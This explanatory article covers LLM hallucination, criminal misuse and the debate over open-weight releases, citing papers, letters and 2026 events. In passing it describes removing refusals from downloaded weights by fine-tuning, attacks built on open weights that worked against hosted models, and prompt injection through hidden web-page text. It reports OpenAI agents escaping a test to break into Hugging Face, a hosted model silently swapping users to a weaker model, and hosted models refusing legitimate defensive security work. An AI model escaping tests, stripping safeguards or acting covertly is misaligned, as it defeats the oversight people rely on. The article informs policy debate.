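# False outputs and illegal use of large language models, and the case for and against releasing them openly

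## Two kinds of failure, and what it means to release a model openly

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text, such as answers, summaries, translations and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The models sometimes produce false statements in the same assured tone as true ones, and some people use them to commit crimes. Both problems affect whether the developer of a capable model should keep it on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download. A developer cannot take back a published model, so much of the dispute over publishing is about how serious the two problems are and whether publication makes them worse.

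### Hallucination

Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* defines it in similar wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had over 100 expert contributors, uses a slightly wider definition that includes misleading information. These errors are dangerous because they are plausible, so a reader can't spot an invented date as easily as a garbled sentence.

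In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Three popular models were also asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and they gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong.

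Those are falsehoods about the world. A model can also be unfaithful to a text that the user has supplied. In one line each:

- False about the world: "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June."
- Unfaithful to a document: the user's contract sets a notice period of 30 days, and the model's summary gives 60.

Technical papers call errors about the world "extrinsic" and errors that contradict the user's own prompt "intrinsic". Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind with the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. There is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. An output can have one kind of error without the other. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the document is unfaithful but not false, and a faithful summary repeats any mistakes in the document. The two kinds of error also need different tests, because a checker can compare a summary with its source but needs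 outside knowledge to catch a wrong birthday.

A false answer does harm when somebody relies on it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research with invented court cases they believed were real. Bengio and colleagues' examples include an invented discount fare for bereaved passengers.

A model can avoid such errors by answering that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A related property is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are true. It still makes mistakes, but a user who can see the confidence level has some idea of where to expect them.

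### Illegal misuse

Illegal misuse is the deliberate use of a model to commit or prepare a crime. Fraud is the most familiar form. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who imitate the voice of an executive or a relative to ask for money, and others who use a victim's imitated voice to authorise bank transfers. Blackmailers fabricate intimate images and threaten to publish them. Other people make sexual images of adults without their consent, or of children. Intruders use models to find flaws in software and to write malicious code. Help with biological or chemical weapons is the gravest form, and the one with the least evidence of actual cases.

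Cloned voices and fake photographs usually come from audio and image generators, which many commercial products combine with a language model. A language model can itself write the text of a scam, such as a phishing email that tricks its reader into giving up a password. What Bengio and colleagues call malicious use is wider than illegal misuse, because it includes attempts to manipulate opinion, many of which are legal.

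Their survey classifies hallucination as a malfunction, separate from misuse, and the distinction is sound. A hallucination is an error, and it harms a user who trusted the model. In illegal misuse, the model typically works as designed. Its output is correct, or at least effective, and the victim is usually someone other than the user. Progress on one problem can therefore make the other worse. For example, a model that makes fewer mistakes about chemistry is more useful both to a student and to someone planning a poisoning.

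The two problems can't be told apart just by checking whether the output is true. A phishing email contains false statements, but they are not hallucinations, because the user asked for them. Some cases involve both problems. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that another person's AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, malfunctions when it opens the page.

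### What a developer makes

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each small processing unit in a neural network acts on the others. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and enough hardware can run the model. Some small models run on a personal computer, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, though users can rent them. For a much larger model, with about 8 trillion weights, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post defending open models in the newsletter Interconnects, gives a rough guess of a hundred chips and $10,000 a day. The post adds that leading models also depend on elaborate software tools, which do not come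 with the weights.

The first stage of training, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other data through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Given a question, the base model may answer it or write more questions, since lists of questions are also common in its training data. Developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

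Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and reward or penalise its outputs, until it answers helpfully, refuses some requests and expresses doubt. Much of a model's skill now also comes from this stage. The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and credits post-training with every improvement, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026). The score on one test of command-line work rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. Anyone with the weights and the skill can do it, with far less data and computing power than the original training took.

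Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Some are in the weights, mainly the refusals that a model learns in post-training. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards are outside the model: filters that check requests and answers, staff and software that watch for abuse, and bans on offending accounts. These run on the host's servers, so they don't come with downloaded weights. The refusals do, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

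### Degrees of access

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, though people commonly speak only of open and closed models. At one end is a model that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. A developer may instead offer a model only through an app or website, or may add an API, which lets customers' own programs send requests and receive answers. Some developers also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer sends in training examples and can use the adapted model but does not receive its weights. The survey's example is OpenAI's GPT-5. All of these are hosted models, and when the weights are private people also call them closed.

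The next option is to publish the weights. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models. A few developers also publish the training data and code, with or without limits on use.

The biggest change along this range comes when users can download the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a host can check who its users are, limit how much they use the model and block them at any time, whereas a copy on a private machine may go unmonitored. Honest users also benefit from having their own copy, because they can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model as they like and rely on the same version next year, when a hosted model may have changed without notice. The developer cannot undo the release. Download sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues note that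 a developer cannot make everyone who has a copy install a correction.

Openness in this sense differs from ease of use. Far more people can use a free chatbot with private weights than a downloadable model that needs $200,000 worth of chips. Many people who use open-weight models do so through a host. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other organisations could host the model. A user who dislikes one host's rules can then switch to another or run the model themselves.

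Companies and newspapers often call such models open source, but the term is wrong for most of them. Open-source software comes with its human-readable code and permission to use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Weights alone do not disclose the data and code that produced them, and their licence may restrict what people do with them. The licence for GLM-5.3 allows commercial use, but a firm with yearly revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The announcement by Moonshot (月之暗面), *Kimi K3开放日*, allows free use inside a company or within a product for end users, and refers everyone else to a special licence. Moonshot published a technical report and some of its training software alongside the weights, but the announcement does not list the training data. Specialists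 still disagree about how much a developer must publish, and what conditions it may set, for a model to count as open source.

A developer can also use staged release, which widens access step by step, for example by first giving the model to vetted testers, then offering hosted access, and then publishing the weights. Uplift and marginal risk help in judging each step. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. A new model might give a novice criminal considerable uplift over a search engine but add little marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already free to download.

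### Three senses of "inherent"

Many people say that false outputs and criminal use are inherent in language models. They may mean any of three things, and the remedy depends on which one.

A risk can be provably unavoidable, meaning that a theorem shows every model of a certain kind must have it. Hallucination has such theorems. Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models, and *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, sets out when their result makes hallucination unavoidable: the model must be calibrated, and a large enough share of the world's facts must be missing from its training data. Kalai and Vempala themselves warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and a model that always abstains is a counterexample, since it never hallucinates, though it is useless.

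Present training practice can also make a risk unavoidable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests reward guessing because they score accuracy and give no credit for admitting ignorance. If they are right, some hallucination persists because of scoring methods that the field could change.

The risk may also be inseparable from the ability that makes the model useful. An engineer repairing a flaw in a program and a thief exploiting it must both find it first. Bengio and colleagues observe that safeguards that block security questions too broadly hamper defenders. Better training can't remove the danger without also removing the skill. Society can still control who gets access, prepare for the damage or decide that the benefit is worth the risk. Later sections cover which of the three senses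 fits each risk.

### Main releases, 2019–2026

- February to November 2019: OpenAI at first withholds the full version of its model GPT-2, then publishes it in stages, smallest version first.
- March 2023: The weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered to approved researchers, leak onto the open internet.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, whose results on a number of tests are comparable to those of OpenAI's closed model o1, by the account of Bengio and colleagues.
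- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3 as a hosted model, promising the weights in the Kimi launch post, and releases them on 27 July, as reported by Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.
- August 2026: Zhipu launches GLM-5.3 on 14 August and publishes the weights on 28 August, after what IT之家 describes as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

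## The case for releasing capable models openly

Supporters of open release hold that the developer of a capable model should normally publish its weights. Some defend only the weaker claim that governments should not stop developers who want to. A company can consistently hold this weaker view and still keep its own best model private. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also takes the weaker position, proposing that the law permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would deal with it.

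Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, listed four reasons people support releasing models openly in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). Some have investments or products to protect. Scientists want to study the models. Others fear that a few groups will hold too much power, and some think that nobody is entitled to control such a technology.

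### The open letter of July 2026

The most prominent statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. News reports usually credit it to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who publicised it on X, but Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft steered it. The letter appeared eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. On 22 July a White House adviser had accused Moonshot of building K3 by covert distillation, in this case training it on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable. Moonshot denied it. US officials had also repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

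The letter asks policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks them not to treat all distillation as theft. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter does not commit its signatories to publishing any models.

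The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. A few days later, 77 organisations had reportedly signed, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face (the main download site for open models), the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Amazon and Lambert's Interconnects. Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

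Many signatories stood to gain from open models. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, examined the first 25 signatories. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on its own open models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but its cloud business also hosts open models, and supporting them protects it from dependence on one supplier. Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Investment firms back startups that could not afford to train a large model. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model developers among the first 25 had all already published weights.

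Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest on the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models, though a ban on Chinese ones would protect US companies from competition. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate. The arguments still have to be judged on their premises.

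### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It has four premises:

1. People increasingly depend on AI models for information, work and public services.
2. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable ones.
3. A company that keeps its weights private decides alone who may use the model, at what price, and what the model will refuse to do.
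4. Anyone who has the weights can make those decisions for themselves, or offer the model to others on different terms.

The third premise has recent support. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 switched users to a weaker model, without telling them, when their requests looked like attempts at distillation. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch, as Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and describes open models as the only counterweight.

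*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of the benefits. It lists five: more people get to decide what a model may do, application developers can innovate more freely, science moves faster, the public can scrutinise the models, and markets become less concentrated. Under the last heading, it also discusses monoculture, the dependence of many products on one model. Products built on the same model can all fail in the same way at once, much as two flaws in widely used processors, Meltdown and Spectre, exposed computers everywhere in 2018. Users who can modify a model are likely to produce more varied versions of it.

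Publishing a model's weights does not change who owns the chips, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect it to have little effect on the markets for computing and specialised hardware, which a few firms dominate. Supporters answer that companies can compete to host an open model, so even customers without their own hardware can choose between suppliers.

### Inspection and adaptation

Brookings, a Washington think tank, observes that only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed model. Outsiders can only send it questions and read the answers. If the weights are released, they can also study the calculations that lead to an answer, which Kapoor and colleagues consider essential for several kinds of research on safety and security. Companies also regularly retire old versions of hosted models, so nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Safeguards on hosted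 models block some legitimate work too. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a team that needed a model without safety filters because it was simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech.

People who have the weights can also change the model. A hospital can fine-tune it on its own records, and speakers of a language the developer neglected can improve it in that language. Lambert and Xu quote the open-source software saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and say that outside engineers can train out unwanted behaviour, such as censorship.

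The comparison with software is imperfect, because a programmer can read a faulty line of code, but nobody can find an error by reading billions of numbers. Tracing a model's bias to its origin also requires the training data, which most open-weight developers don't release. James Landay makes a similar objection in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), which calls for truly open-source models. Supporters can accept these objections, since they are reasons to publish more, and weights alone still allow research that a chat window does not. Kapoor and colleagues also mention that the developer of an open model generally doesn't see how people use it, and so lacks the feedback that companies hosting their own models use to improve them.

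### What the view implies about false outputs

The argument from inspection also applies to false outputs, although the July letter does not mention hallucination. The letter's closest remark is that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." On this view, hallucination is a defect that researchers should study and correct in public, not a reason to withhold weights. A hosted model invents facts too, and fewer people can investigate its errors. With a downloaded copy, a researcher can look inside the network for signs that the model is unsure, train it to abstain more often, and publish the improved version.

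Supporters also put responsibility on the user. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng compares a language model to a hammer, because whether it helps or harms depends more on how people use it than on how it was made. Ng is writing about misuse, but the comparison also fits the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings, since they could have looked the cases up.

A host, however, can correct its model for every user at once, while a corrected open model reaches only those who download it. But a host can also make its model worse without notice, and a user with a private copy can at least test it before relying on it. If the questions in a public test were in the model's training data, the model will score too well, and outsiders who have only the weights may not be able to tell.

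### Privacy and independence

Kapoor and colleagues note that being able to keep data on their own systems is particularly important for organisations in health care and finance, because rules often govern how they store and transfer records. Suppliers also cannot withdraw or reprice a copy that an organisation holds itself. Supporters point to June 2026, when a US export restriction led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models altogether. The Stimson Center warns that foreign governments may conclude from this that American models are unreliable and turn to Chinese ones.

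Shao and Graylin (2026) acknowledge in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that most users don't want to host a model themselves, because they would need chips, security and maintenance. These users' data therefore still goes to some company. Shao and Graylin reply that users can choose a host in their own country, so the data stays there even if the model is Chinese.

Open weights also give users independence only for the version they already have. China's commerce ministry is reportedly considering export controls on weights, according to Fierce Network, and these could cut foreign users off from later models. Their existing copies would keep working but fall behind newer models.

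### Tools for defenders

The letter argues that attackers will use advanced AI whatever responsible developers do, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Hosted models are a poor substitute when they refuse security work because they can't tell a defender from an intruder. Supporters most often cite Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in in July 2026 after hosted models refused to help.

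In the Anthropic post, Amodei argues that defenders can benefit from a model without benefiting more than attackers. He says a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years even in the best case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that while only closed models have a dangerous skill, defenders with access to them can prepare. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the risk from releasing the weights of a model with such a skill "persistent and irreversible."

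On the point about timing, the Stimson Center expects open models to match today's closed ones within about a year, so it argues that governments would do better to spend on repairing software faster than on controlling access. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April 2026. Supporters have a weaker answer on biology, because the letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, where an engineer can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. Getting a new vaccine to a population takes much longer.

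### Bans and development elsewhere

The last argument is that a ban in one country binds only that country's developers and law-abiding users. Developers in several countries can train capable models, and weights cross borders easily, so criminals can download a foreign model. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are already Chinese. If American developers left the field, Hedlin argues, the rest of the world would adopt Chinese models, and the United States would lose its best means of spreading safer designs. Shao and Graylin add that American firms would pay more than their foreign competitors for similar quality. Amodei, who is on the other side of the wider debate, agrees that stopping US businesses from using open models would not reduce misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are rarely legitimate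 US businesses.

This is a reason against a ban by one country, but it does not show that any particular release is wise. If every government reasoned this way, none would restrict open releases, and an agreement between the main countries would avoid the problem. Hedlin replies that the United States would negotiate better if it had open models of its own, because both sides would then be making comparable commitments.

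### Lambert on Mythos, April 2026

Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. Some commentators concluded that an equally capable open model would arrive before the world's software was ready, and that governments should act against open models in general. Lambert replied that week in Interconnects.

In the first part of the reply, Lambert estimated that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's new ability. Lambert called this delay a blessing but objected to treating it as fixed. Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, though they might stay close in coding because so much of the training material is public. The relevant gap is therefore the one in hacking skill, which nobody had measured well.

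Lambert's second point is that the largest models are expensive to run. Lambert guessed that the leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion weights and Mythos perhaps twice as many, compared with about 1 trillion for the largest open models. Far more people could download a model of that size than could afford to run it. Lambert wrote that release would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

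The third argument is that earlier alarms about open models subsided. People called them extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and the alarm subsided both times. Many had expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable somewhere between those two models, but other bottlenecks limited the harm.

These points are not equally strong. High running costs deter a lone teenager more than a government or an organised gang, and costs tend to fall. The size gap shrank quickly, as Kimi K3, unveiled three months later, has 2.8 trillion weights. In July AISI estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Past false alarms are also weak evidence about a model that can do things GPT-2 and GPT-4 could not.

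Lambert conceded part of this at the time. The danger from GPT-4 had been largely hypothetical, but the world's software is plainly vulnerable, and Lambert accepted that cyber abuse might be a "red line" beyond which releasing a text model becomes "morally grey." Image generators, in Lambert's view, had already crossed a line by enabling sexual deepfakes. If open models kept pace in hacking and Mythos did little for defenders, Lambert was willing to consider monitoring, and if necessary regulating, hacking ability specifically. Lambert still opposed a general ban, because the country that imposed it would lose its influence over the technology. In October, after a wave of newly disclosed software flaws, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this optimism but admitted to being "nervous about it."

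## The case for withholding the weights of the most capable models

Elizabeth Seger, who calls concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, was also the lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early academic case for keeping some of them closed. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that open publication has so far done more good than harm in most AI development, but argue that some future models could reverse this, for example by helping people make biological weapons or attack power grids. They argue that developers should not publish the weights of such models, "at least not initially." They did not claim that any model available in 2023 was already too risky.

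People who hold this view usually welcome open weights for weaker models, but they object to publishing the strongest ones because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can monitor, correct or withdraw the model, and can still publish it later.

### What a host can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers has four main controls over how people use it.

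- Screening requests. The host can pass every request and answer through a classifier, a second program that recognises dangerous content, and block whatever it flags. Anthropic does this for biological weapons. Someone who runs a private copy can leave the classifier out.
- Banning accounts. The host can see when one customer sends a suspicious series of requests, and can close the account. Anyone can download published weights anonymously, so the developer has no account to close.
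- Patching. When people find a way round the safeguards, the host can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. With an open model, a criminal has every reason to keep the old version.
- Shutting down. The host can withdraw the model altogether, whereas private copies keep working.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has a similar list. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, whose author generally favours open models, argues that nearly all of Amodei's own proposals for making AI safe assume that criminals do not have the weights.

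Publishing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of open models to develop attacks that also worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can also inspect its customers' training examples, but nobody inspects how people fine-tune their own copies of a published model.

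All four controls sometimes fail. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a host can try again after a failure.

### Releasing now or waiting six months

The irreversibility of releasing weights matters most when a developer expects to learn something important soon. Waiting then lets the developer decide with better information, a benefit economists call option value.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring society 1 unit of benefit a month beyond what the hosted version already provides, and that newer models will make it obsolete in 24 months. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication will also cause 200 units of irreversible harm. Six months of testing would show whether it is dangerous.

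If the developer publishes now, the expected result is 24 − (0.1 × 200) = 4 units. If it waits and publishes only a model that proves safe, it has a 90% chance of providing the remaining 18 months of benefit, so the expected result is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Waiting is better, even though the model is probably harmless. With a lower chance of danger, the delay costs more than it saves:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait six months, publish if safe |
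|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 16.2 |
| 3.3% | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 1% | 22.0 | 17.8 |

In general, let p be the chance of danger, L the harm, D the benefit lost during the delay and R the benefit that remains after it. Waiting is better when p × (L − R) is greater than D. Here D is 6 and L − R is 182, so the break-even point is 6/182, or about 3.3%.

The example assumes perfect tests, but waiting can be better even with imperfect ones. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the tests catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 7.1 units, compared with 4 for publishing at once. If the tests catch fewer than about a third, publishing at once is better. A delay without any testing wastes six months unless other people use the time to prepare. If they could reduce the harm from 200 units to 10, publishing even a dangerous model in month six would be worth 18 − 10 = 8 units. That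 is why Seger and colleagues recommend withholding "at least initially" and expect that some withheld models will later become safe to publish.

Nobody knows the real values of p and L, so the formula can't settle the dispute. Supporters of open release can reasonably choose a small p and a large D. Those who want to wait can point out that developers have judged their own models badly. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

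### Attack and defence

Supporters of open release often draw an analogy to software, where publishing code and disclosing flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues reply with a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which the balance depends on five factors: whether attackers or defenders would get the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how easily those solutions spread.

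Ordinary software does well on these tests because attackers are likely to find a flaw by themselves, a programmer can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. With AI models, researchers often can't tell which part of the network causes a fault. Their remedies tend to be partial, and many copies of the model never receive them. Seger and colleagues therefore expect publishing highly capable models to favour attackers, but they call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary from model to model.

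The case for withholding weights seems stronger for biology than for hacking, because software is much quicker to fix. Defenders against hacking can get a lot of help from hosted models without having the weights. For example, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, asked a hosted model to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them.

Seger and colleagues also answer the argument about concentration of power. They doubt that publishing weights gives the public much say in how companies and governments use AI, and they note that a developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and become stronger. People can share in a model's benefits without each having a copy. For example, a few authorised users could run a drug-discovery model that might also design poisons, and the resulting medicines could be available to everyone.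 To give the public a say in decisions, Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation. These are weaker safeguards than having the weights, because they depend on companies and governments agreeing to share power.

### Amodei and Brockman

The best-known holders of this view today run companies that sell hosted models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good." His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that powerful models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks,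 or will behave unsafely themselves. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, because developers who release them give up the controls they would have as hosts.

The Anthropic post asks governments for three things:

- to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- to act against industrial-scale distillation
- to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones

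Amodei wants the tests to establish whether open models are more dangerous, and says that new training methods may make them safer. A developer whose model failed would presumably have to keep the weights private, so the rule could block particular releases without banning all open models. In an August post on X, reported by Fortune (2026), he rejected the idea that people must choose between regulating AI and distributing it widely.

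Anthropic restricts its own models more than these proposals would require. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, the programme through which the company gave defenders access to Mythos in April. In August, Baptista and Chen reported that only vetted organisations could use the model.

OpenAI has a similar policy for hacking skills. In *The Defender's Window*, a post of 17 August 2026, Brockman explained that the company had been giving these abilities only to trusted defenders since earlier that year. Meanwhile, other companies had published models only a few months behind. He warned that the next such model, due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape." He didn't name it, but The Next Web noticed that his link led to Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

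Brockman gave the warning about three weeks after OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open weights, and he did not call for a ban. He urged organisations to search their systems for weaknesses at once, and thought AI might eventually give defenders the advantage. His post also recommended several OpenAI products, though he acknowledged that competitors sell alternatives.

### Commercial interest

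Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios observed in July. Free weights threaten that business. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential." In AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to protect its revenue.

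David Sacks, an investor who formerly advised President Trump on AI, says that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition," according to Fierce Network. Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the position, however. Most of the people who wrote the 2023 paper worked at universities and research institutes, and AISI, a government body, shares their concern. Anthropic has arguably lost business because of its warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which 5 of every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics accused the company of helping to cause the June ban on foreign access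 to its newest models.

### Errors that stay in old copies

Another reason to withhold weights, apart from crime, is that companies build products on published models, and the products inherit the models' faults. Seger and colleagues note that users of ordinary open-source software fail to install updates more often than not, and expect the same with open models. Some users don't know an update exists, and others find it incompatible with the rest of their system.

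The paper's examples are biased output and vulnerability to attack, but the same reasoning applies to hallucination. If a model regularly states the wrong maximum dose of a drug, a host that learns of the error can add a correction for all its users. A clinic that fine-tuned its own copy a year ago must hear about the problem, download the new version, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Until it does, its staff may keep reading the wrong dose.

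A host's ability to correct a model's factual errors is a weaker reason for withholding weights than the danger of misuse. Seger and colleagues point out that safety updates often remove abilities, so users who want those abilities refuse the updates. A factual correction removes no useful ability, and honest users who hear of it will want it. The host can also correct an error only if it knows about it.

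### Abuse of hosted models and rivals that publish

Critics reply that keeping weights private does not prevent abuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe cites Anthropic's own reports of hackers who used its hosted models, including for espionage. OpenAI's own agents, running on closed models, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face after escaping from a test. OpenAI has also written in a cybersecurity plan that criminals do not need the most advanced models to do real harm, so withholding only those models leaves much crime unaffected.

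These cases show that hosts' controls miss some abuse, but not that the controls are useless. Anthropic could report the abuse because it could see what its customers were doing. Saxe considers GLM-5.2 the greater emergency partly because criminals can run it privately.

The harder objection is that one company's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. GLM-5.2 was released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its hacking skills similar to those of a closed model from February. Also in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it as an admission that governments can no longer keep such skills from attackers. Weights can also leak, as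 LLaMA's did. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because the files are small enough to share easily.

This objection makes the decision less important but doesn't necessarily reverse it. In the invented example, suppose that a rival is 80% likely to publish an equivalent model tomorrow, which would serve honest users and criminals equally well. The expected value of publishing falls from 4 units to 0.8, and that of waiting falls from 16.2 to 3.2, so waiting is still better. To reverse the decision, a critic has to show that the rival's release would reduce the benefits of publishing by a smaller proportion than it would reduce the harms. Hedlin tries to show this with an argument about American influence over safety standards.

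Those who favour withholding mostly defend it as a way to gain time for defenders. Developers in several countries would have to withhold their weights to gain more than a short delay. Amodei says that testing would need to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 gives some support to the hope of Chinese cooperation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first.

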